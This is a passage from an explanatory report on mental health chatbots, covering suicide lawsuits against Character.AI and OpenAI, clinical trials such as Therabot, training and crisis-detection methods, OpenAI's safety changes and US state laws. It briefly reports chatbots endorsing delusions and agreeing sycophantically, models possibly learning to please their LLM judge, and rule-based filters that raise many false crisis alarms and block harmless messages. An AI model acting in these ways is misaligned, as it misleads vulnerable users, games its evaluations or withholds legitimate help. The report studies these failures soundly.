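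In January 2026, the parties agreed in principle to settle, and the plaintiffs ended the case permanently on 15 October. Three other family suits against Character.AI ended in the same way that month. The terms of the Garcia settlement are not on the docket, and a settlement is not an admission or a finding that the app caused a death. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy on 12 October and was looking for a buyer.

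The cases against OpenAI are at an earlier stage. A California court began coordinating twelve of them in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December there were 33, all before one judge in San Francisco. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would protect it from stricter product liability rules (Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026)). In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over the Connecticut deaths, but that ruling also did not decide what caused them (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)).

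State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, and also of collecting children's data without proper consent. A state could win on either point without proving that ChatGPT injured a particular person.

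### Why individual cases can't settle the question

Some of ChatGPT's users would die by suicide even if it had no effect on anyone. The global suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. Applied to the 900 million users that ChatGPT reports, this gives:

900,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 81,000 deaths a year

The real figure could be quite different, because users aren't a random sample of the world's population. But the estimate shows that many people will have talked to ChatGPT before they died, and that some will have talked to it about suicide. The existence of such cases is not evidence that the chatbot raised the risk.

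By the same calculation, if ChatGPT raised users' suicide risk by 1%, it would cause about 810 deaths a year, and a 1% reduction would prevent about as many. Lawsuits and news reports wouldn't reveal either change, because they will include some deaths in both cases and can't include suicides that never happened.

Details of a case can still support or weaken a causal claim. It matters whether the person was ill before using the chatbot, whether the chatbot raised a harmful idea or merely failed to challenge it, and whether, and how soon, the person acted on something specific in a reply. A full log is much more useful than extracts, but even a full log cannot show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

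Sophie Rottenberg's death shows the difficulty. She was 29 and died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, her family discovered nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT therapist she called Harry. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Her human therapist, parents and best friend did not know she was suicidal. Her parents did not sue, but her mother, Laura Reiley, told NPR she believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to others.

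If Reiley is right, the chatbot did harm even though no single reply was clearly wrong, because it gave her daughter a place to confide that didn't lead to human help. This possibility is serious, and tests of individual replies would miss it. But many people hid suicidal thoughts from their therapists and families long before chatbots existed, and Rottenberg might or might not have told someone if she hadn't had ChatGPT.

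### Trials of benefit

Randomised trials, unlike individual cases, include a comparison group. Those of purpose-built chatbots have mostly found that people's symptoms improve.

Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) report the best-known trial in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College had trained on therapy conversations written by experts. They randomly assigned 210 US adults with symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, to use Therabot for four weeks (106 people) or join a waiting list (104 people). The table shows the average change in each group's symptom scores, using a different scale for each condition. A larger fall is better.

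| Condition | Therabot, 4 weeks | Waiting list, 4 weeks | Therabot, 8 weeks | Waiting list, 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | −6.1 | −2.6 | −7.9 | −4.2 |
| Anxiety | −2.3 | −0.1 | −3.2 | −1.1 |
| Eating disorder risk | −9.8 | −1.7 | −10.2 | −3.7 |

The scale for depression runs from 0 to 27, so a fall of 6.1 points is substantial. But people on the waiting list improved too, by 2.6 points, or more than 40% as much. A user who felt much better after a month with Therabot might give it all the credit, although part of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. The difference between the groups was still large by the usual standards, at 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations depending on the condition and when it was measured.

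Participants used Therabot for more than six hours on average. They rated their bond with it about as highly as patients in other studies rated theirs with human therapists. The trial did not test whether the bond caused the improvement.

A chatbot can easily look effective when compared with a waiting list, because people on the list know they are missing out, may postpone other efforts to feel better and have no reason to expect improvement. Trials that give the comparison group something else to do have had less impressive results. In *Increasing Engagement with Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy (CBT) using Generative AI* (2024), McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues gave 540 people with symptoms of anxiety or depression either an app with a generative chatbot or a digital workbook. Over six weeks, people used the app more than twice as often as the workbook, but symptoms improved about equally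 in both groups. The researchers work with Limbic, which makes the app.

*The use of artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* (Spytska, 2025) compared a chatbot called Friend with human therapists in a trial of 104 women in Ukraine with anxiety disorders, many of them living in areas of active fighting. After eight weeks, anxiety scores had fallen by 45% to 50% among women who saw a therapist and by 30% to 35% among those who used the chatbot. The women in therapy improved more, but they had three sessions a week, far more than most patients anywhere receive. The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show how much of the chatbot group's improvement would have happened without help.

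Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) combined 15 randomised trials in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents*. Chatbots reduced depression by 0.64 standard deviations and distress by 0.70, but did not significantly improve general well-being. The confidence interval for depression ran from 0.17 to 1.12, so the average effect could be anywhere from slight to very large. Stamatis and colleagues cite this review in support of chatbots built on LLMs, but many of the trials tested older chatbots that chose from prewritten replies.

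Trials of LLM chatbots have been slower to appear. *Charting the evolution of artificial intelligence mental health chatbots* (Hua, Siddals and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 160 studies and found that only 16% of those on LLM chatbots had tested whether patients got better.

### People who say a chatbot helped

Many users report benefits that no trial has measured. In the survey by Rousmaniere and colleagues, nearly two-thirds of people who used LLMs for mental health support felt their mental health had improved as a result, while 9% had encountered a harmful or inappropriate reply. Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) interviewed 19 users for *"It happened to be the perfect thing"*. Some described a chatbot as a safe place to talk without judgment at any hour, and some said it had improved their relationships or helped them through grief. Several were frustrated by safety messages that interrupted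 them when they most wanted to talk.

Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. Thirty of them (3%) reported that the app had stopped their suicidal thoughts.

These accounts call for the same caution as the lawsuits, because in both, people judge in hindsight what part a chatbot played in causing or preventing something terrible. The students may be right, but suicidal thoughts often pass, and we can't know what they would have done without Replika. The survey also included only people who were alive and using the app, so anyone the app had harmed would have been less likely to take part.

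The students' reports of chatbots saving lives and the families' accounts of chatbots ending them should be held to the same standard. It is more reasonable to treat both as evidence that such effects are possible than as proof that they occurred. Estimating how common they are requires other evidence.

### When the alternative is no care

Whether a chatbot leaves people better or worse off depends on what help they would otherwise have had, and many would have had none. The World Health Organization's *Mental Health Atlas 2024* (2025) reports a global median of 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people, and poor countries have far fewer. Only 6.9% of people with mental disorders worldwide receive effective treatment, according to research that Stamatis and colleagues cite. In the United States, they report, fewer than a fifth of psychiatrists can see new patients, median waits are between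 43 and 67 days, and 137 million people live in areas with too few mental health professionals.

A good therapist would do better, but that is irrelevant for someone in this position. Even a chatbot with obvious faults could leave them better off than no help would, just as Therabot looked good compared with a waiting list. This is the best argument for accepting some risk.

Despite the shortage of professionals, some chatbot users have other sources of help. Rottenberg had a therapist. In the German clinic, people already in therapy used chatbots about as often as people who had never had therapy. Someone without a therapist may still be able to phone a sister or a helpline, or use a search engine. In HELP-Med, people who used whatever they normally would at home did at least as well as people with a chatbot.

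An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a chatbot improves a symptom score by 2 points for people who would otherwise have had no help, and worsens it by 3 points for people whom it draws away from a friend or therapist. If 70% of users would have had no help, the average effect is:

(0.7 × 2) − (0.3 × 3) = 0.5 points better

If only 50% would have had no help, it becomes:

(0.5 × 2) − (0.5 × 3) = 0.5 points worse

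The chatbot and its replies are the same in both cases. Researchers who want to know its overall effect therefore need to find out what its users would have done without it, which most studies don't investigate.

An average also doesn't show how the effects are distributed. If a chatbot slightly relieved the distress of thousands of people and contributed to one death, the average would still be favourable. Whether that would be acceptable is partly a moral question, and the answer depends on whether the developer could have prevented the death without losing the benefit.

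### From supervised trials to everyday chatbots

People in the trial used Therabot under conditions that ordinary users don't have, so its results may not apply to ChatGPT, even though both hold fluent conversations about feelings.

Staff in the Therabot trial read the conversations and intervened fairly often, 28 times among 106 people in a few weeks. They contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate replies, such as medical advice, 13 times. Some of those exchanges might have ended badly without supervision, so the trial shows the combined effect of Therabot and its supervisors.

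The researchers also excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. General-purpose chatbots gave their worst replies to simulated users with mania or psychosis, so the trial left out some of the people most at risk. A trial that ends after eight weeks also can't detect problems that take a year to develop.

Therabot's makers designed it to treat particular conditions, and participants knew they were in a treatment study. ChatGPT has no treatment plan unless a user asks for one. People come to it for help with homework or recipes, may end up talking about despair, and can continue all night.

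General-purpose chatbots have some advantages over Therabot. Their current models are far more capable than the older open models Therabot ran on, and newer models often give safer replies in tests. A person who would never download a therapy app may already have ChatGPT on their phone. Such a chatbot may now help some people as much as Therabot did, or more, but its fluency alone is not evidence of this. A useful trial would give an unsupervised general-purpose chatbot to people who would use one anyway, compare it with what they would otherwise do, and follow them for long enough to record hospital admissions as well as symptom scores.

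## What has been done to reduce the failures

Staff in the Therabot trial read the conversations and corrected bad replies. Nobody can do that for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, so developers and researchers have looked for remedies that need less human work. They have mostly measured the effect on replies, not on users' health.

### Training on what therapists value

General training rewards replies that ordinary raters like, which may not be the ones a therapist would choose. Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, tried to correct this in several steps:

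1. They collected 26,483 messages from people seeking counselling.
2. Experts in social work and psychiatry wrote seven principles for a good reply. Some were basic, such as empathy and safety. Others came from counselling theory, such as helping clients explore their own thoughts.
3. For each message, four models drawn from a pool of 20 wrote a reply.
4. GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 to 5 on each principle.
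5. When two replies to the same message differed by at least one point on average, they became a training pair, with one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". This produced 34,329 pairs.
6. The researchers trained small Llama models on the pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO).

DPO adjusts a model so that it becomes more likely to write the chosen reply and less likely to write the rejected one, compared with the model before training:

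margin = log(new probability of chosen reply / old probability) − log(new probability of rejected reply / old probability)

If training doubles the probability of the chosen reply and halves that of the rejected one, the margin is log 2 + log 2, or about 1.4. Training increases the margin, but less strongly for pairs the model already separates well. In the best version, the model also wrote eight new replies to each message, and a reward model picked the best and worst as another pair.

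Before training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat GPT-4o in 29% of comparisons. Afterwards it won 87%, or 77% when its replies had to be about as long as GPT-4o's. However, GPT-4o judged these comparisons and had also scored the training pairs, so the model may partly have learned to write replies that GPT-4o rates highly. Two therapists checked 200 pairs, and one agreed with the labels on 184 and the other on 170. This agreement supports the labels, although the researchers had already removed the closely matched pairs.

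Single replies can't teach a chatbot to run a session. Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on whole conversations with simulated patients. An LLM judge scored each conversation on nine skills from cognitive behavioural therapy and flagged four kinds of safety violation, such as recommending medicines or failing to address a crisis:

reward = sum of nine skill scores (each from 0 to 1) − 0.1 × number of violations

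Licensed practitioners who did not know which model they were reading gave the original an average skill score of 0.15 and the trained version 0.57. The rate of safety violations fell from 0.38 to 0.20. The model improved most in skills where earlier studies had found chatbots weak, such as setting an agenda and asking for feedback. The remaining violations are unsurprising because, under the formula, a chatbot that committed all four would lose 0.4 points, less than it could gain by raising one skill from zero to half marks.

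Training for empathy alone has a drawback. Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, surveyed 335 people with experience of mental illness, and 63% ranked empathy as their top priority. They then trained models with different goals and compared their replies to 600 questions. An LLM judged the replies in the roles of 50 of the people surveyed.

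| Training goal | Comparisons won on empathy | Comparisons won on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy only | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| Empathy and safety | 77.6% | 62.6% |

These are win rates against other models, so 62.6% is not the share of replies that were safe. When the researchers added four more goals, the model's safety lead over the untrained model was no longer statistically significant. Clinicians preferred the model with the added goals to the untrained one, but they hardly agreed with each other about which reply was better overall (a kappa of 0.05).

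*Empathy by Design* (Umucu, Solis and colleagues, 2025) applied DPO to questions from people caring for relatives with dementia. A language model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 questions, one meant to be friendly and simple and the other rude, cold and full of prescriptions. No clinicians chose between the replies. After training, Llama 3.1 8B's score for factual correctness rose from 0.73 to 0.78. Its empathy score rose from 0.70 to 0.73 in the results table, but from 0.71 to 0.83 in the text. The method can teach a chatbot not to be rude, but few chatbots are rude. Carers are more likely to meet a kind answer that misses the problem, and the training pairs contained no rejected answers of that sort. All the scoring was automatic, so it is also unknown whether carers would notice the difference.

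### Editing a clinician's message

In *From Generation to Collaboration*, Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026) tried to combine a doctor's accuracy with a chatbot's kindness by having the doctor write the reply and an LLM rewrite it more warmly. Doctors in a hurry may send replies that are correct but curt, and chatbots may include invented facts in their kind replies.

One study used 163 messages from men who had had surgery for prostate cancer, along with their clinicians' replies, which averaged 66 words. About 91% of the questions needed information from the patient's own record, so a chatbot without access to the record could not have answered them properly. Two LLM judges rated the edited replies as more empathic than the originals more than 90% of the time.

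To see whether the facts survived, the researchers split each message into separate medical facts and calculated two scores:

recall = original facts that are still in the edited message / all original facts

precision = facts in the edited message that the original supports / all facts in the edited message

Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 92% of the facts in surgeons' original messages (recall), and the originals supported 91% of the facts in its edited versions (precision). Three smaller open models kept only 78% to 80% of the original facts, and 21% to 25% of the facts in their edited versions had no support in the originals. These models did worst on the shortest messages, apparently because they added material to fill them out.

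Telling Gemini to be "extremely" empathic reduced precision from 0.91 to 0.78. Two urologists read the 163 messages edited by Llama 3.1 and flagged 32. The most common problem was a suggestion to book a follow-up that the doctor had not requested. Others included false reassurance and guesses about the patient's condition.

A stricter instruction improved accuracy but reduced warmth somewhat. On the 14 questions that didn't need a patient's record, Gemini's precision was 0.93 with the strict instruction, 0.89 with the simple one and 0.40 when it wrote the answer from scratch. The 0.40 overstates the danger of letting the model write freely, because a medically correct answer could still differ from the doctor's. There is still a good case for having the model edit a doctor's answer, since the doctor supplies the facts and can catch additions before the patient sees them. But catching them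 depends on the doctor rereading a message they thought they had finished, and the study did not test whether doctors do this or how long it takes.

### Instructions against agreement and stigma

Instructions are very easy to add to a chatbot and take effect immediately. In the tests already described, they reduced sycophancy and stigmatising language. But an instruction aimed at one failure can worsen another, as the instruction to put accuracy first did.

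Unequal answers are harder to fix this way. A developer can tell a model to ignore a patient's race, but the model may still infer it from a name or dialect. Also, a patient's sex or age should sometimes affect the answer.

### Detecting a crisis and changing the reply

Chatbots often recognise a crisis without offering suitable help, so detection alone may achieve little. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses detected risks to guide the chatbot's reply. A small classifier reads each message together with the earlier conversation. If it flags a risk, a second model checks whether the person is really in danger or is using a figure of speech. If the danger seems real, the system adds a crisis protocol to the chatbot's instructions before the chatbot replies.

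The researchers, who work at the digital health company Sword Health, ran pairs of simulated conversations, one with this system and one without. The two conversations in each pair were identical until the system confirmed a risk. Five psychologists judged whether the chatbot had responded properly, with suitable questions, crisis resources and follow-up.

| Model | Proper response without the system | Proper response with it |
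|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 62.9% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.3% | 87.5% |

The improvement for GPT-5-chat is plausibly between 7 and 50 percentage points. The psychologists saw no clear increase in overreaction, and the replies stayed about as warm or became slightly warmer.

The system flagged 92% of the dangerous conversations, but in about a fifth of them it did so at least two messages after the psychologists had. It also flagged 15% of the safe ones. If only 2 in every 1,000 conversations involved a real risk, about 1% of its alarms would be correct. The true share is probably higher, because the safe test conversations were about mental health, which made them harder to tell apart from a crisis than conversations about everyday topics. The psychologists rated replies only in conversations with a real risk, so the study doesn't show how false alarms affect users.

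Another approach blocks bad replies instead of improving them. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026), two trainee clinical psychologists settled on four rules. One requires a reply to someone in crisis to include a crisis service, and another forbids a reply from giving a dose for a medicine it names. A language model answers 15 factual questions about the conversation, a text search checks for the US emergency numbers, and fixed rules then determine whether the reply is let through. Anyone can trace a decision to a particular rule and fact.

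That is an advantage over an LLM judge. Given the same rules, a judge running on the same model wrongly marked 55 of 65 replies as needing a crisis service they already included. But the judge had a lower rate of false crisis alarms, 28% compared with 48% for the fixed rules. The researchers had programmed their system to assume the worst whenever a fact was uncertain. After they revised the rules and questions, it blocked 16% of replies to 500 borderline but mostly harmless messages, up from 6%. The clinicians saw these figures and chose to keep the cautious setting. Lyu and colleagues don't claim that their system is safer, and they have not tested the message that a user would see in place of a blocked reply.

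Some commercial products already use layers like these. In the therapy app Ash, a confirmed suicide risk brings up the crisis banner and puts the chatbot under closer monitoring for up to five exchanges, according to Stamatis and colleagues.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has published more about its changes than other developers have, partly under pressure from lawsuits. In 2025 it acknowledged that its safeguards worked well in short conversations but could become less reliable in long ones (THE Journal, *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features*, 2025). It then updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, on 3 October (OpenAI, *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card*, 2025).

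The company described the work in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal replies, rating the model's answers and reviewing definitions of good behaviour. ChatGPT also began to switch sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and to suggest breaks during long sessions. OpenAI reported these results:

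| Measure | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in undesired replies in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies as judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Replies passing automatic tests, before and after | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

The clinicians' figures are the most useful because they don't depend on OpenAI's software. They also show the smallest improvement, and the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. The figures for real use are relative, so without the starting rate a reader can't tell how many bad replies remain. OpenAI did not separately measure the effect of switching models.

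All the results also depend on what OpenAI counts as desirable. In one of its examples of a desirable answer, the chatbot acknowledges the fear of a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, then says, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." Clinicians who follow the guidance against blunt contradiction might rate that sentence lower.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time to respond to danger that builds up slowly. If someone hinted at suicide on Monday, an innocent-looking question on Wednesday may get a more careful answer. In difficult tests of this kind on GPT-5.5 Instant, safe replies improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm. The summaries averaged 4.3 out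 of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes, which could affect conversations the user thought were unrelated.

In outside tests, newer OpenAI models endorsed delusions much less often than GPT-4o did, which is consistent with the improvement OpenAI reports. But in the Sword Health study, psychologists judged that GPT-5-chat on its own handled a crisis properly only about 63% of the time. Researchers also found in early 2026 that the crisis banner in ChatGPT Health could vanish when a user added normal blood results. The Sword Health team tested the model through a developer interface, which may lack some of the app's safeguards, so the 63% figure doesn't directly contradict OpenAI's. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's claims about real use because only OpenAI has the conversations.

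### Alerting someone the user trusts

A hotline number leaves a suicidal person to make the call. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced a feature that can bring in someone they know, described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026):

1. An adult user names another adult in ChatGPT's settings.
2. That person receives an invitation and has a week to accept. Until they do, the feature is inactive.
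3. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
4. Trained staff review the case, with the aim of finishing within an hour.
5. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message asking them to check in. It mentions self-harm but includes nothing the user wrote.

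Parents could already receive similar alerts about a teenager's linked account. The human review should prevent many false alarms, and the user's consent makes the loss of privacy easier to justify.

Trusted Contact can help only people who have set it up, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found in September that users were unlikely to hear of it. The reporter, her editor and several other users had never received a notice, and a colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it. When asked about the feature aloud, ChatGPT replied that the question might be about another app, and it confirmed that the feature existed only after the reporter insisted. OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact did not yet work in voice mode, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who type messages showing suicidal thoughts and serious distress. By then it may be too late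 for a contact to accept the invitation.

Experts who spoke to NPR saw some value in the idea. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University said OpenAI should ideally offer it to everyone before an emergency. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention charity, said people in her support groups had asked for an option they could set up while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, said suicidal people often believe they are a burden, so those who have never told anyone may be reluctant to name a contact.

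OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave no figures. It has not published evidence that the alerts lead to contact or prevent harm.

### What the rules require

Ohu, Burrell and Jones (2025), in *Public Health Risk Management, Policy, and Ethical Imperatives*, described a "regulatory vacuum" around therapy chatbots. By then, several US states had begun to fill it. The table describes five early laws as the states passed them in 2025. Other states have since taken up similar bills.

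| State and starting date | Main requirements | Failures it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, May 2025 | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI. The law restricts advertising and the sale of users' data. | Posing as human |
| Nevada, July 2025 | Companies may not offer AI programmed to provide professional mental health care, or claim that it can. | Any failure in a product offered as professional care |
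| Illinois, August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy. They may use AI for paperwork and support, but not to communicate therapeutically with clients. | Any failure in a product offered as therapy |
| New York, November 2025 | AI companions must have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, and must regularly remind users that they are not human. | Crises without a referral; posing as human |
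| California, January 2026 | Companion chatbots must have and publish a similar procedure, with extra protections for children. Injured users can sue. | Crises without a referral; posing as human |

A separate California law, also in force since January 2026, forbids AI products to imply that they hold a health care licence.

The New York and California laws address the failure that is easiest to check, a missing referral. A chatbot could comply by showing a hotline number without calming the user. None of the five laws sets a standard for medical accuracy or forbids a chatbot from agreeing with a delusion, and they do little directly about stigma. Their definitions also leave gaps. New York's law covers systems that, among other things, ask users unprompted questions about their emotions, so whether it covers a general-purpose chatbot that mostly waits for questions is arguable.

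Medical regulators could address more of the failures, because a medical device has to be safe and do what its maker claims. But in the United States and the United Kingdom, whether a product counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended purpose. An app sold to treat depression may count, while a general-purpose chatbot running on the same model usually doesn't, even if more depressed people use it. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) explained how it applies this test in its February 2025 guidance on digital mental health technology. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consulted its advisers on generative AI in mental health that November, when it had not yet authorised any such device.

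Professional guidance is broader but not binding. In a November 2025 health advisory, the American Psychological Association warned people not to use general-purpose chatbots or wellness apps as a substitute for a qualified professional. The World Health Organization's guidance on large AI models in health, first published in January 2024, covers errors and bias across medicine. It recommends that governments require independent audits after a product's release. Such audits would help settle claims that only developers can now check.

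### Whether bans take away help

The main objection to laws like Illinois's is that many people who use a chatbot for therapy can't get a therapist, and a ban doesn't shorten their wait for one. A ban may also remove the wrong products. People in Illinois can still talk to ChatGPT about their despair, but a company can't offer them a chatbot designed for therapy, even if it had reduced depression in a trial.

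Supporters of the Illinois law can reply that people who believe they are already in treatment may stop looking for a therapist, so a company should not be able to market its product as therapy without showing that it works unsupervised. Therabot achieved its good results while staff were reading the conversations. The law also allows self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, and it lets therapists use AI for notes and other support, which could give them more time for patients. Ohu and colleagues likewise argue that AI should support therapists and not replace them.

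The reply justifies requiring evidence before a company may offer a chatbot as therapy, but not keeping the ban on a product that has supplied that evidence. A rule allowing such products, with human supervision where the trials relied on it, would address the worry about false promises and take less away from people who have nobody else to ask. It would still not cover the general-purpose chatbots that most people use.
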